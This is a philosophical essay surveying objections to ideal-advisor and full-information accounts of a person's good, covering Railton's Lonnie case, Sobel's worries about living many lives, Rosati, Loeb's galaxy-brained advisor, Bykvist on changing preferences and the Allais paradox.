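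So the advisor has to treat some of Lonnie's psychology, such as his dislike of certain drinks, as part of the circumstances, and correct other parts of it. Tubert distinguishes the two by whether a desire depends on other desires through reasoning. For example, someone may want to take the number 5 bus because she wants to go to the beach and believes the bus goes there. An advisor can criticise such a desire if the belief is false or the reasoning is bad. Other desires, such as a longing for the beach that someone simply wakes up with, don't rest on further desires, and the advisor has to accept them as they are. By this rule, Lonnie-Plus accepts Lonnie's wish to feel better and discards his desire for milk to the extent that he wants it as a remedy. If Lonnie also simply craves something familiar, Lonnie-Plus should accept that craving too, and satisfy it if he can do so safely.

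Railton's sequel to the story happens to fit this. Lonnie drinks the milk, feels much worse, and then notices a sign for 7-Up, a familiar, clear drink. He drinks several bottles and recovers by morning. After a few more trips and upset stomachs, he has a settled taste for clear drinks when he is ill, perhaps without knowing why they help.

The sequel also bears on an objection in Eric Wiland's *Good advice and rational action* (2000), that people have no access to what their fully rational selves would advise and can take advice only from other people. Lonnie can't consult Lonnie-Plus, but trial and error brings him closer to what Lonnie-Plus would want for him, because his body responds to the same facts that Lonnie-Plus would rely on. Railton admits that this mechanism is unreliable and that someone may live a whole life without noticing a fundamental interest. It works best when feedback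 is quick and the choice recurs, as with drinks, whereas Ruth may have only one career.

Tubert's rule works less well for Ruth than for Lonnie. Ruth's love of applause probably doesn't depend on another desire, so her advisor would have to treat it as fixed, like her other tastes, even though she wants to be rid of it. To take her ideal seriously, the advisor would need further instructions about which of her basic desires to treat as fixed and which to oppose.

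### Whether the advisor reading escapes every such case

The advisor reading avoids the conditional fallacy because it changes the advisor and leaves the advisee as she is. Kate Manne's version, however, lets the advisee change too. Manne proposed that a person has a reason to do something only if she would be at least somewhat motivated to do it after a conversation in which an ideal advisor reasoned with her. This advisor is an imaginary human being who is informed, rational, wise and kind.

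Hyun objects that talking to an ideal advisor may change what the person has reason to do. In one example, Ms Introvert gets lonely like anyone else, but any conversation exhausts her for weeks. After a long time alone, she has an excellent reason to ring an old friend who is in town, but talking to an ideal advisor about it first would leave her too exhausted for more company. In another, Mrs Prideful loses all her ordinary concerns whenever she deals with someone far more rational than she is. She is hungry and has a reason to eat a snack, but she wouldn't want one after talking to an ideal advisor.

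Manne had already answered a simpler case. Williams's man with the petrol has a reason to find out what is in his glass, but after a full conversation with his advisor he would already know, so he would have no wish to find out. Manne suggests stopping the conversation early, when the advisor has said only that the glass doesn't hold what he thinks. Hyun accepts that this may work for the petrol case but points out that it doesn't solve the case of Ms Introvert, because even the shortest chat exhausts her.

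Railton's and Smith's advisors never meet the people they advise, so they can want Ms Introvert to ring her friend. But the advisors are still altered people, and the alteration can affect what they want for somebody else. We can adapt the Mrs Prideful example to show this. Imagine a man who would stop caring about anything if he had full and vivid knowledge of all the suffering in the world. He is hungry, and a sandwich would do him good. His ideal self has that knowledge, so he wants nothing for anyone, including the man. The advisor reading then implies that the sandwich isn't good for him. This is the conditional fallacy again, but in the advisor's wishes for the man rather than in the man's own motives.

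Robertson mentions in a footnote that an advisor may need to know only the relevant facts, and might recognise that someone is ignorant of something without knowing it either. An advisor who knew about hunger and sandwiches and not much else wouldn't despair. This remedy works well for sandwiches and drinks, where we can easily say what is relevant. For Ruth's choice of career, deciding which facts are relevant is a large part of deciding what matters.

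### Why the advisor should care

Advice is worth having only if the advisor wishes you well, and full information doesn't guarantee that. Shemmer compares the ideal self to John, who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. John's desire is about what the neighbour does, but it serves John's goals and isn't evidence of what is good for the neighbour. Likewise, if an ideal self wanted a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for his actual self, we shouldn't conclude that hard work was good for the actual self. The ideal self might just have a perverse wish to see the actual self suffer. Being good at choosing means to ends doesn't help, since the advisor can use that skill for whatever ends he has. Shemmer also reports Rosati's worry that becoming fully informed could change someone so much that we can't rule out her acquiring repugnant traits in the process.

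Requiring the advisor to be benevolent is the obvious repair, but it makes Railton's account circular, because being benevolent towards someone means aiming at her well-being, which the account was supposed to define. Subtler repairs have the same problem. For example, an ideal self with a trained palate might love expensive wine but know that the actual self wouldn't enjoy it enough to justify the price. We could tell him to want for the actual self whatever he wants for himself, except the things she wouldn't enjoy enough. Shemmer objects that determining what counts as enough already relies on pleasure and well-being.

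Railton's wording suggests a different answer. Lonnie-Plus considers what he would want if he were in Lonnie's shoes, and someone who expects to have the stomach ache himself doesn't need to be kind to want it to stop. This gives him a motive without mentioning Lonnie's good, and it probably explains why the Lonnie case is so persuasive. The answer is less convincing when the advisor cares about more than his own comfort. A man who learned in full detail about the harm he once did might want to be punished for it. Another might want to give all his money to strangers and live on very little. Each would want this for himself, expecting to live with the result, but we hesitate to say that it would make his life go better. If we ask him to think only of what he wants for his own sake, we are relying on the idea of his good again. The difficulty is milder for an account of reasons like Smith's,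 because a person can have good reason to make sacrifices, but even Smith has to exclude an advisor who is merely spiteful.

In place of benevolence, Shemmer proposes two weaker constraints on the ideal self's advice: it must be reasonable, and it must be possible in principle to justify it to someone the actual self has good reason to trust. Suppose the ideal self goes through a religious conversion that his information permits but doesn't require. He now wants his actual self to convert too, but this would be unreasonable from the actual self's standpoint, even after learning of the ideal self's wish. Shemmer thinks this limits what the ideal self can justifiably want for the actual self. The constraints exclude much bad advice without using the notion of well-being. But Shemmer says the resulting version of Railton's view, which he considers the only coherent and determinate one, falls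 short of what we ordinarily mean by a person's good.

A recent objection concerns tastes that the advisor has and the advisee lacks. In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang (2025) imagines David, who is miserable in a foreign city and is about to turn on the radio, which has only boring news. He doesn't know about a music festival near his flat. If ideal David wants him to go because full information has made ideal David a music lover, actual David still has no reason to go, since he may not care for music. If ideal David relies on what actual David already desires, Zhuang argues, then the value of going depends on David's state of mind and Railton can no longer call it objective.

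The second half of this dilemma seems weak. Railton says that value exists only because humans do, and by "objective" he means only that value doesn't depend on what we think about it. He also has an answer to the first half, because the facts that Lonnie-Plus considers include Lonnie's ability to acquire new tastes. Ideal David can ask whether an evening at the festival would give actual David a love of music, or whether only the idealisation would. If the festival would, he can recommend it even though actual David feels nothing yet. This answer assumes that ideal David is trying to find something actual David will come to love, which full information alone doesn't make him do.

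### Better off dead

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel doubts whether anyone could be fully informed. He also raises the possibility that an ideal self who has grown used to a far better existence might judge that the actual self would be better off dead. He compares this to how we might regard our own lives after an accident that left us with severe mental damage. The advice isn't absurd in itself, since death can sometimes be good for a person. The objection is that the ideal self may give it because the actual life is so much worse than the ideal self's own, even though it might be a perfectly good life.

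People who have asked whether this objection also threatens coherent extrapolated volition have offered several replies. One is that the advisor would rather raise the actual self to his own level than have her die. We have already described how to turn her into him, so we could do it. This might be a serious option for a very powerful AI, but it doesn't help Lonnie, who has to choose between drinks and can't become omniscient. When the actual self can't be raised to the advisor's level, he still has to compare an ordinary life with none, and he is as biased as before.

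Another reply attributes the advisor's bias to people's habit of judging outcomes as gains or losses from their current position. Experiments suggest that a loss hurts roughly 2 to 2.5 times as much as an equal gain pleases. Because these judgments shift with the starting point, they can lead a person to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Idealisation has to remove such inconsistencies anyway, and an advisor without them would no longer see the actual life as a terrible loss. If he also accurately understood the actual person, he would see that modest improvements would delight her.

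The reply is promising, but fear of loss can't be the whole explanation. Suppose we score death at 0, an ordinary life at 10 and the ideal self's existence at 100. Measured from 100, the ordinary life is a loss of 90 and death is a loss of 100, so the advisor should prefer the ordinary life however heavily he weighs losses. He will prefer death only if he scores the ordinary life at −90, by how the fall would feel, and death at 0, because the dead feel nothing. He is then mistakenly imagining living the actual self's life with his own memories of something better. The actual self has no such memories, and a fully informed advisor knows this.

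More information therefore won't correct the ideal advisor's wishes, since he already has all of it. His wishes would have to follow what he knows about the person he advises, but Railton concedes in a footnote that an ideal self may find it psychologically impossible to set aside entirely the desires that come with his own position. We can require that the advisor's ranking not change with his starting point. This doesn't seem circular, because the requirement is formal and doesn't mention what is good for anyone. But many rankings would satisfy it, including one that puts every ordinary life below death from every starting point.

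A stricter proposal is for the actual self to fix the standards of judgment in advance, so that nothing the advisor experiences can change them. She might choose a weighted average of long life, happiness and influence on the world. This would protect her from an advisor who had come to despise ordinary lives. However, someone who can already write down the right standards and weights has little need of an ideal self, and if she gets them wrong, the advisor can't correct her.

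Some critics dismiss the objection because it gives the ideal self human weaknesses such as disgust and despair. That is fair if the ideal self is only a method for estimating what is good for someone, since a good method needn't have human feelings. It is less fair to Sobel, who is attacking the claim that an improved version of Lonnie determines what is good for Lonnie. Lonnie-Plus's wishes have a special claim on Lonnie only if Lonnie-Plus is still a version of him. If Lonnie is the sort of man who would despair at losing so much, removing that trait from Lonnie-Plus makes him less like Lonnie.

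## Whether a fully informed self is possible

It is easy to imagine an advisor like Lonnie-Plus, who knows all about one traveller's stomach and the drinks on sale. Ruth's advisor needs far more knowledge, because she must know what it is like to live through two whole careers. In the mid-1990s several philosophers, including Sobel in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that nobody could have this kind of knowledge of all her possible lives.

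Some arguments against the possibility of a fully informed self are much stronger than others. An idealised-preference account concerns what someone *would* want, so it may refer to a person who will never exist, much as physicists calculate with frictionless surfaces. The objection that no human memory could hold a thousand lives is therefore weak, because we can suppose a better memory. A much stronger objection is that the definition of the ideal self contradicts itself. Nobody, however gifted, can read a detective story for the first time while remembering who did it. If full information requires something like that, no ideal self could exist, and there are no idealised preferences on which to base the account.

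### Why facts may not be enough

In his 2009 defence of idealisation, Sobel explains that an ideal self needs experience as well as facts because she must understand accurately what her options would be like. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, in which the taster cleanses her palate between flavours and is equally hungry for each. A list of ingredients couldn't replace the tasting. Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges. On this test, if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one of them for itself, leaving morality aside, that option does more for her well-being.

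People can't experience a life before choosing it. The philosopher L. A. Paul writes about transformative experiences, which a person can't know until she has them and which may change her deeply. Becoming a parent is the standard example. Other parents can tell her a good deal about it, but they can't fully convey what it is like. An essay on Paul in Commonweal adds that people can't try out committed lives, because a commitment isn't supposed to be easy to reverse. Ruth could spend a week on a hospital ward, but only as a visitor who could leave.

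All this limits the actual Ruth, but Paul's point doesn't by itself rule out an ideal Ruth who has somehow had the experiences.

Philosophers disagree about what a new experience adds to what we know. In Frank Jackson's example, Mary has learned every physical fact about colour in a black-and-white room, and then sees something red. Some say that she learns a new fact, others that she comes to know an old fact in a new way. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, declines to take sides. A critic of full information needn't take sides either, because on both views Mary lacked something her books couldn't give her.

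One could reply that whatever Mary lacked has no bearing on value. Anton Tupa took this view in a doctoral thesis that the writer known as Gwern discusses in *Against utilitarianism*, an online analysis of Sobel's argument. Tupa thinks a judge could assess a life flawlessly from facts about it, without taking the point of view of the person living it. He is surely right about some comparisons. A reader of Gwern's analysis imagines Alice, who spends a day with a good book, and Bob, who spends it being beaten up by angry baboons. We can rank those two days without having lived either. But not every comparison is that easy, and Ruth's is harder. She already knows that nurses value the work, but not how much she would value it herself, or whether it would make up for giving up the cello.

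### Reports, successive lives and erased memories

Sobel considers how an ideal self might learn about the lives open to her. She could rely on reports of them, or live them one after another, with or without having her memory erased each time.

Suppose ideal Ruth gets an honest report from every woman she could become. The nurse writes that the night shifts are deeply rewarding, and the cellist writes the same about playing Bach. To compare them, ideal Ruth has to know what each woman means by "deeply rewarding", and neither can fully explain that to someone who has not felt it. Scores out of ten don't help, because each woman reserves ten for the best thing she has known. Sobel holds that a person can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them. His claim is much more plausible for lives built around an unfamiliar good than for Bob's day with the baboons.

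So ideal Ruth might live the lives in turn and remember each one. But Sobel argues that experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. Campbell gives the example of someone whose possible lives all include November 1963. The news of President Kennedy's assassination will shock her the first time, but in later lives she will know it is coming and won't feel what the person who really lived that life would feel.

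In some lives, not knowing the alternatives is part of the experience. Sobel's example is an Amish person who doesn't know what other ways of living are open to her. An ideal self who entered that life remembering Paris and graduate school would not find out what it is like for someone who has never known anything else. She might miss what she remembered, or enjoy the quiet as a relief, but the Amish woman does neither. The ideal self's memories would probably also change what she did, so her life would differ outwardly too.

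A fully informed self would have to know what each possible life is like from the inside, and for some lives this is a contradiction. If a life feels as it does partly because the person living it knows nothing else, nobody can experience it that way while remembering other lives. More intelligence or a better memory would make the problem worse. The argument covers only lives that depend on ignorance in this way, but they may be common. For example, a cellist who also remembered a life spent calming frightened patients for thirty years might find an encore trivial, though she would love it if she had only ever played.

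Erasing the memories removes the contradiction, because Ideal Ruth is then ignorant at one time and informed at another. She lives one life, forgets it before living the next, and gets all her memories back at the end. Campbell compares this to a dream that seems real while it lasts and that the dreamer recalls vividly on waking.

Sobel has two objections to this version. When the memories return, ideal Ruth looks at each life from a standpoint very different from the one she had while living it. Suddenly remembering a life may also be quite unlike living it. For example, a woman who prayed every night before she lost her faith remembers that the prayers comforted her, but the comfort may now seem to her a kind of mistake. If ideal Ruth remembers her contented lives in this way, she may judge them to be worse than they seemed when she lived them.

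The example also suggests that the problem isn't hopeless. The woman who lost her faith knows something about belief that a lifelong atheist doesn't, and an ideal memory could preserve more of it. But whether her earlier comfort or her present doubt should count for more is a question about values, and she could know everything about both states without having an answer.

Sobel's other objection is that the whole process might drive the ideal self mad. We could simply require her to stay sane. But perhaps anyone who resembled Ruth closely enough to speak for her would go mad, and anyone who could stay sane through thousands of lives would be too unlike her. Then no ideal self would meet both requirements. This would rule her out, but it depends on a guess about how much of Ruth could survive the treatment, and nobody has evidence about that. (Sobel's suggestion that such an advisor might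 think Ruth better off dead concerns the quality of her advice, not whether she could exist.)

### One point of view on every life

In *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) attacks an assumption that even the amnesia version needs. Rosati doubts that we could occupy a single point of view that takes in all the points of view we would have as the people leading our possible lives. We like to think that we could choose well among those lives if we could look down on them all at once from such a "birds-eye point of view".

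Norlin makes another comparison with ice cream. Choosing liquorice over peach doesn't change a person's tastes, but choosing between lives often does, as when the choice is between sympathy and obtuseness. An advisor needs a sympathetic person's emotional responses to appreciate the sympathetic life, and she has to be able to do without them to appreciate the obtuse one. According to Rosati, an advisor who could fully appreciate both would be so much of a chameleon that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

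Sobel similarly worries that full information removes limitations that "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" (quoted in Murphy 1999). Ruth loves the cello partly because she took it up, rather than something else, at a particular age. If she also experienced every other childhood open to her, it is hard to say why she should still favour the cello.

Norlin answers that Rosati doesn't show that a fully informed advisor is impossible, only insists that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems. Beaulieu argues that a person with enough memory could appreciate very different viewpoints, and Campbell explains how, using the example of someone choosing between becoming a sadist and becoming a philanthropist. He concedes that nobody can fully feel the sadist's delight in suffering and the philanthropist's delight in relieving it at the same moment. But he points out that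 nobody can taste chocolate and strawberry separately at the same moment either, and we can still say which we prefer.

The strength of Rosati's argument depends on what it takes to appreciate a life. If appreciating the sadist's life means sharing his values, the advisor has to both approve of cruelty and abhor it, which no coherent person could do. If it is enough to remember accurately how the life seemed from inside, a single advisor could appreciate both lives. But she must then rank them by values of her own, which information doesn't supply. She might use the actual Ruth's present values, if these can survive so much experience of other lives. If they can't, the advisor may know everything about nursing and music and still have no wish about which Ruth should choose. The condition of existence would then fail in a less obvious way, since the advisor could exist but the wish would not.

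### Comparing lives two at a time

Campbell thinks that a judge could compare lives in pairs. The judge can enter any of a person's possible lives as often as he likes, forgetting who he is while he is in it. After each pair, he says which life felt better on the whole. That life gets two points and the other gets none. If he can't confidently tell them apart, each gets one.

The points deal with the fact that two lives can each be too close to call against a third, but not against each other. For example, the judge may be unable to rank touring with the orchestra against nursing, or nursing against teaching the cello, but still be sure that touring felt better than teaching.

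| Life | Against touring | Against nursing | Against teaching | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touring | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Nursing | 1 | – | 1 | 2 |
| Teaching | 0 | 1 | – | 1 |

Touring ranks above nursing, although the judge couldn't tell them apart in a direct comparison. This ranking is reasonable if each life has a definite place on a single scale of satisfaction, as Campbell assumes. Touring clearly beats teaching and nursing doesn't, which is some evidence that touring is higher on the scale. But if touring and nursing are good in ways that no common scale can measure, the extra point reflects only the fact that teaching happened to be on the list.

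The method also answers Don Loeb's objection that an advisor who had to go through lives repeatedly would become bored or bitter. Campbell's judge forgets each time, so every visit is like the first. Campbell thinks anyone who could enter the same lives should rank them in roughly the same way, because the satisfaction is already in each life and the judge only has to notice it. He suggests that even a laboratory rat might be able to compare two experiences by pressing levers.

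That makes the judge much easier to believe in than Rosati's advisor, but only because he has a much easier question to answer. Campbell asks which life feels best from the inside, and he keeps this separate from the question of which life is best for the person. He points out that a person's most satisfying life might be one in which he becomes a serial killer, and hopes that most of us, once idealised, would not want that life for our actual selves. Campbell's judge could tell Ruth which career would feel better. She also wants to know how much that should matter compared with what she could do for patients, and the judge can't tell her that.

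### The same facts in different forms

Perhaps a fully informed self doesn't need lived experience. Brandt's definition required only that a person confront the available facts repeatedly and vividly, which seems much easier. Velleman objected in his 1988 article on Brandt that the same facts can be represented in different ways, which can affect a person's desires differently.

Ruth could learn about deaths on a ward from a percentage, a film, or a letter by a patient's daughter. All three might be accurate about the same deaths, but the percentage might leave her calm, the film might put her off nursing for good, and the letter might make her want to start tomorrow. Choosing the most vivid presentation doesn't help, because the film and the letter are both vivid. Showing her all three doesn't help either, because someone still has to decide how long she spends on each and which she sees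 last.

Campbell quotes Velleman as saying that a person isn't capable of knowing everything, so she could know everything only if her psychology changed significantly. Many different changes might make this possible, and the resulting people might want different things. Campbell notes that choosing one change and ignoring the rest risks being arbitrary, or being a way to get the result we wanted.

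"Ruth with full information" doesn't pick out any one version of her. Each version, with her own enlarged mind and way of picturing the facts, might exist and have definite wishes, so this doesn't show that an informed Ruth is impossible. But the problem remains even if the objections to living many lives fail.

### An advisor too large to understand

Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) begins with cases in which nobody would object to more information. A thirsty man stops wanting the liquid in a glass when he learns that it is poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged stops wanting it after learning that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused.

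Loeb finds two intuitions behind full-information theories. The motivational intuition is that a person's good must be connected with what moves her. The epistemic intuition favours the desires of someone who knows more. The poison case satisfies both, since the thirsty man cares about staying alive before and after he learns what is in the glass. Loeb argues that no single theory can accommodate both intuitions. They can conflict as the information grows. A few facts redirect a person's concerns, but knowledge of every possible life might replace them, and her better-informed desires would then no longer be connected with what moves her now.

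Rosati raises a related objection about empathy. An advisor needs empathy to grasp how much a blunt woman hurts her friends by listing their faults. But the woman may lack empathy, and so may not care what the advisor wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to order chocolate pie.

A more recent thought experiment takes this to an extreme. Joe meets an ideal version of himself, galaxy Joe, whose brain is the size of a galaxy. Full information would require a memory far beyond any human's, and the enormous brain illustrates how alien its owner might be. Galaxy Joe shows him his favourite world, which consists of intricate patterns of light, probably not conscious, bouncing between microscopic mirrors. Galaxy Joe can't explain its appeal, except to say that it is a bit like happiness and perhaps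 a bit like abstract jazz. Joe could create this world or a world of happy puppies playing in the grass. He likes the puppies, but galaxy Joe warns him that choosing them would be a ridiculously severe mistake.

Joe would agree with galaxy Joe's advice if he became galaxy Joe, but that can't reassure him, because he would also agree with a cult leader if the brainwashing worked. Nor can he check the advice, because he lacks the concepts in which galaxy Joe thinks. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* attributes the appeal of desire-based accounts to the intuition that the standard for someone's life shouldn't be completely alien to her own ends. Joe's case is disturbing because galaxy Joe's ends look almost completely alien to his.

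Comparing people with simpler creatures broadens the worry. An ant could know everything only if we gave it an enormous mind, and almost all of that mind's wishes would come from what we added rather than from the ant. Nobody deciding whether to have an old dog put down would think it right to defer to a vast intelligence that had grown out of the dog. People differ from ants because they have views about how they would like to grow and could reject some enlargements in advance. But those views don't extend to becoming a galaxy-sized brain, and it is unclear how far beyond them an ideal self can go and still speak for the person it came from.

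Unlike Sobel's serial lives, galaxy Joe involves no contradiction. In the story he exists and knows what he wants, but he may be a powerful stranger with Joe's memories rather than an ideal version of Joe.

### Predicting lives instead of living them

Some defenders of coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for a powerful AI, reject Sobel's assumption that an advisor must live the lives it compares. They think the advisor could instead use an abstract model that predicts how the person would experience each life, so it would have no memories to forget and later recover.

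They also deny that the person who has lived a life is always the best judge of it. A heroin addict may think that heroin is a great idea. An advisor should predict this, but shouldn't adopt the addict's craving and count it as a reason to give her the drug. On this view, the advisor should judge by the person's present values, including her present concern that her later desires be satisfied. The example shows that living a life can corrupt someone's judgment as well as inform it, but it is persuasive because we already have reasons to distrust addiction. We have no comparable reason to distrust what Ruth would come to feel about nursing, and her present values may be what she needs to correct.

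The reply acknowledges that the model has a problem of its own. If the advisor has no experiences, it is unclear how it could know what the predicted experiences are like well enough to value them. If the model is so detailed that the people in it have experiences, building it creates people who can suffer, perhaps in very large numbers, and someone has to decide what happens to them afterwards.

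Another proposal, also meant for coherent extrapolated volition, is to simulate many versions of the person, each developing along a single path. No version then has to remember two incompatible lives, and the versions could settle their differences by voting. This avoids the amnesia objections but gives up on a fully informed self, since no version has lived all the lives. If Sobel is right that some lives have to be experienced to be judged, each version may misjudge the lives it hasn't led. The proposers accept that such errors might rule out the method as a definition of a person's good, but think it might still estimate her good accurately enough to be useful.

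*Against utilitarianism* replies more aggressively that Sobel's argument proves too much. It rules out any judge who might make a mistake, and every moral theory has cases that nobody could be sure of getting right. Suppose a bomb will destroy a planet if a certain computer program ever stops running. Mathematicians have proved that there is no general method for determining, for every program, whether it will stop. A utilitarian deciding what to do about the bomb may therefore be unable to work out which act is best, but we don't usually think this refutes utilitarianism.

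This answer is fair if the ideal self's wishes are only evidence of a person's good, and works less well if they define it. The program either stops or it doesn't, so the utilitarian's question has an answer even if he never finds it. But if Ruth's good is whatever her fully informed self would want, and no such self is possible, then the question of what is good for her has no answer.

A more promising response is to require less knowledge of the ideal self. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts that require the ideal self to know everything about her options. If we require only that she know all she is capable of knowing, Rosati might accept the account. Murphy likewise allows that a theory with a more modest requirement might escape both Rosati's and Sobel's criticisms. Such a person could certainly exist. Ruth would be an early approximation after a season with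 an orchestra and a year on the wards.

A modest requirement needs a limit on how much information counts. Loeb shows that if we count only what the science of a person's own day could tell her, her good depends implausibly on when she was born. If Lonnie had lived before anyone understood dehydration, milk might have been good for him by that standard, though it would have made him just as ill. We could instead let Ruth's ideal self learn whatever she could with unlimited time and help, but with enough help she might end up as strange to Ruth as galaxy Joe is to Joe.

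## How one person can have several ideal selves

Even if we limit the ideal self's knowledge to what a person could actually acquire, so that such a self clearly could exist, the definition may still fit several possible selves who want different things. This can happen even when the facts are simple and the person knows all of them.

Suppose Marta has ten free hours a day and wishes she were someone who spent at least four hours on music, at least four with her children and at least four volunteering at a clinic. Nobody can be that person, because all three would take twelve hours. We might instead define her ideal self as someone who fulfils as many of the wishes as possible. Three different people fit that definition, because there is time to fulfil any two of the wishes while falling short on the third.

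More information won't help us choose among them, because Marta can already add up the hours. We could instead choose the person whose total shortfall from Marta's wishes is smallest. Someone who spends four hours on music, four with her children and two at the clinic falls short by two hours. Someone who divides the day evenly, with three hours and twenty minutes for each, falls forty minutes short on each, which also adds up to two hours. The total is the same however the day is filled, as long as no activity gets more than four hours. By this measure, Marta has many more ideal selves, including some who fulfil none of her wishes.

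The original three would all want Marta to refuse a job that took six of her ten hours, because she would then have time for only one of her wishes. But if the clinic offered her a permanent post for four hours a day, two would want her to accept and the other would want her to refuse. Marta's wishes therefore meet the uniqueness condition for the job but not for the post.

### Greenie's possible lives

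Marta could settle the matter if she cared less about one wish than about the others. Joshua Gert has argued that strength of desire should settle many such questions. He thinks desires are more likely than objective values to share a single scale. If so, subjectivists, who base a person's reasons on her desires, should leave fewer choices undecided than objectivists, who base them on values that don't depend on what she wants. Horne (2022) replies in *Too many cooks* that subjectivists may leave more choices undecided than objectivists do once they appeal to a person's idealised desires.

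Idealising removes options that appeal to a person only because she is misinformed, but it also adds options she would love if she knew about them. One of Horne's examples is Morris dancing, which might satisfy a need for whimsy and company that someone never knew she had. The corrections leave her with general desires, for health, friendship, interesting work and so on, and a great many different lives would satisfy these about equally well overall.

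Horne's main example is Greenie, who has these ordinary desires and also a very strong desire to protect the environment. She might do equally well as a conservationist, a marine biologist, a climate scientist or a banker who invests in green technology. Subjectivists and objectivists can agree about that. But she might also find friendship, excitement and a sense of purpose in blowing up coal-fired power stations, or in leading a cult that wants humanity to die out. Objectivists can exclude these lives by appealing to reasons against killing people and destroying their property that apply whatever Greenie wants. Subjectivists can't appeal to such reasons, so they may have to accept more lives as ideal for her.

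Greenie might have a single ideal self who can appreciate all these lives and finds them equally attractive, in which case its advice leaves her with a tie. Or perhaps nobody can hold a marine biologist's outlook and a terrorist's in one mind. Then Greenie has several ideal selves, each built from her present desires, and they disagree. The terrorist despises the conservationist for her comfortable life and small contribution, while the conservationist is horrified by the terrorist's violence. Either way, Greenie's desires don't determine what she should do.

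One could object that most people who love nature also hate violence, so a proper idealisation of Greenie would keep that aversion. Horne answers that we can't require an idealisation to preserve every desire, since most people have more desires than can fit into one life. For example, a banker may ruin her health and still think the loss worthwhile because of what she has done for the environment. This answer works only if the aversion to violence is weak enough to be outweighed, and for many people it isn't.

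There is also room to doubt that subjectivism leaves more lives open than objectivism does. Objectivism may admit some lives that subjectivism excludes, such as a soldier's life for Owen Wingrave. The reasons against killing people concern what Greenie is permitted to do, and it isn't obvious that they bear on which life would be best for her. So an objectivist about well-being may find the terrorist's life as hard to exclude as a subjectivist does. But the argument that Greenie could have several ideal selves doesn't depend on which theory leaves more lives open.

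Horne accepts that reasons may work this way but finds it troubling, because tossing a coin, though sensible for choosing a breakfast cereal, is a careless way to choose a life. The paper considers picking the ideal self closest to the actual self, or having the ideal selves vote, but leaves the choice to the actual person.

### When each choice changes the judge

Greenie's ideal selves all start from the desires she has today. A person can also have several candidates for the role of judge because her choice will change what she prefers. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes someone deciding whether to marry. If he marries, his standards for marriage will become so high that he will prefer being single. If he stays single, his standards will be less exacting and he will prefer being married.

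The man deciding about marriage will think he chose wrongly whatever he does. In that respect his choice is worse than the one facing Voorhoeve's artist, Paul, who would prefer whichever of his two lives he was leading.

Suppose we judge his options by the preferences he actually ends up with. Then marriage is the worse option if he marries and the better one if he doesn't. To find out which is better, he would have to know what he was going to do, but that is what he was deliberating to decide. If we instead choose one of the two selves as the judge, we need a reason to prefer that self, and their preferences don't give us one.

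More information might help some people. A man may want to be married only on condition that he would still want it once married, and he will lose the desire if he learns that he wouldn't. But Bykvist points out that personal ideals are usually not conditional in this way. Someone who thinks marriage sacred may want to be married even if he would later stop caring about it, just as a person can want to be honest even in a future where he has become a contented liar. Two well-informed selves with different ideals can therefore still disagree. We could make them agree by stipulating that an ideal self wants only what is objectively desirable, but then objective desirability would determine the person's good and the ideal self would be unnecessary.

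Bykvist also uses changing preferences to show that two natural principles contradict each other. One is that a life is good for a person if and only if she favours it while living it. The other is that if she would prefer one life to another whichever she was living, the preferred life is better for her. Suppose a person would rate two lives as follows, with positive numbers for lives she favours, negative numbers for lives she is against and zero for indifference.

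| | Her rating of life 1 | Her rating of life 2 |
|---|---|---|
| While living life 1 | 0 | −2 |
| While living life 2 | 8 | 6 |

By the first principle, life 2 is good for her but life 1 is not, because she would be indifferent to life 1 while living it. A life that isn't good can't be better than one that is, so life 1 is not better than life 2. But she rates life 1 above life 2 in both rows, so by the second principle life 1 is better.

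Bykvist gives up the second principle. On his view, each possible self judges only the life it leads, and we compare the strength of those judgments. In the table, we compare 0 with 6 and conclude that life 2 is better for her, although she would prefer life 1 whichever life she led. If the man would rate his marriage at −2 if he married and single life at 6 if he stayed single, he should stay single.

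This gives a consistent answer, provided that we can compare how strongly two possible selves favour their lives. But like the method that Voorhoeve criticises, it could imply that Paul should become a banker against all his present values. It also changes the kind of theory we are considering. An ideal self was supposed to settle what is good for a person by comparing her options. Here the person's attitudes still determine her good, but no improved version of her makes that comparison.

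### A perfect reasoner in the cafeteria

Economists meet a similar problem in much smaller choices. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), students who had just received a coffee mug and were asked whether they would sell it valued it at a median of $7.12. Students choosing between a mug and a sum of money valued it at only $3.12. Both groups could go home with the same things, so the difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show whether the first value was too high or the second too low.

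Many economists treat such inconsistencies as mistakes and try to work out what people would prefer if they reasoned correctly, a method called preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this method assumes that each of us contains a rational chooser with stable, consistent preferences, whom faulty psychology prevents from acting on them. They know of no psychological theory that explains how this inner agent would form its preferences.

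A puzzle devised by Maurice Allais shows how one inconsistent person can become consistent in two ways. The first choice is between $500,000 for certain (gamble 1) and a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing (gamble 2). The second is between an 11% chance of $500,000 (gamble 3) and a 10% chance of $2,500,000 (gamble 4). Many people take gambles 1 and 4. Leonard Savage did too, although this pair of choices broke the rules of rational choice that he had proposed.

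To see why, Savage imagined a lottery with a hundred tickets. Tickets 12 to 100 pay $500,000 in both gambles of the first choice and nothing in both gambles of the second, so they are no reason to prefer one gamble to the other. On the remaining eleven tickets, gambles 1 and 3 pay the same, and so do gambles 2 and 4. A consistent person therefore takes either 1 and 3 or 2 and 4. Savage asked himself whether he would give up $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000, and found that he wouldn't. He switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3 and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they see no reason to think it was the only correct way to resolve the conflict. Savage would have satisfied his rules equally well by keeping gamble 4 and switching from gamble 1 to gamble 2.

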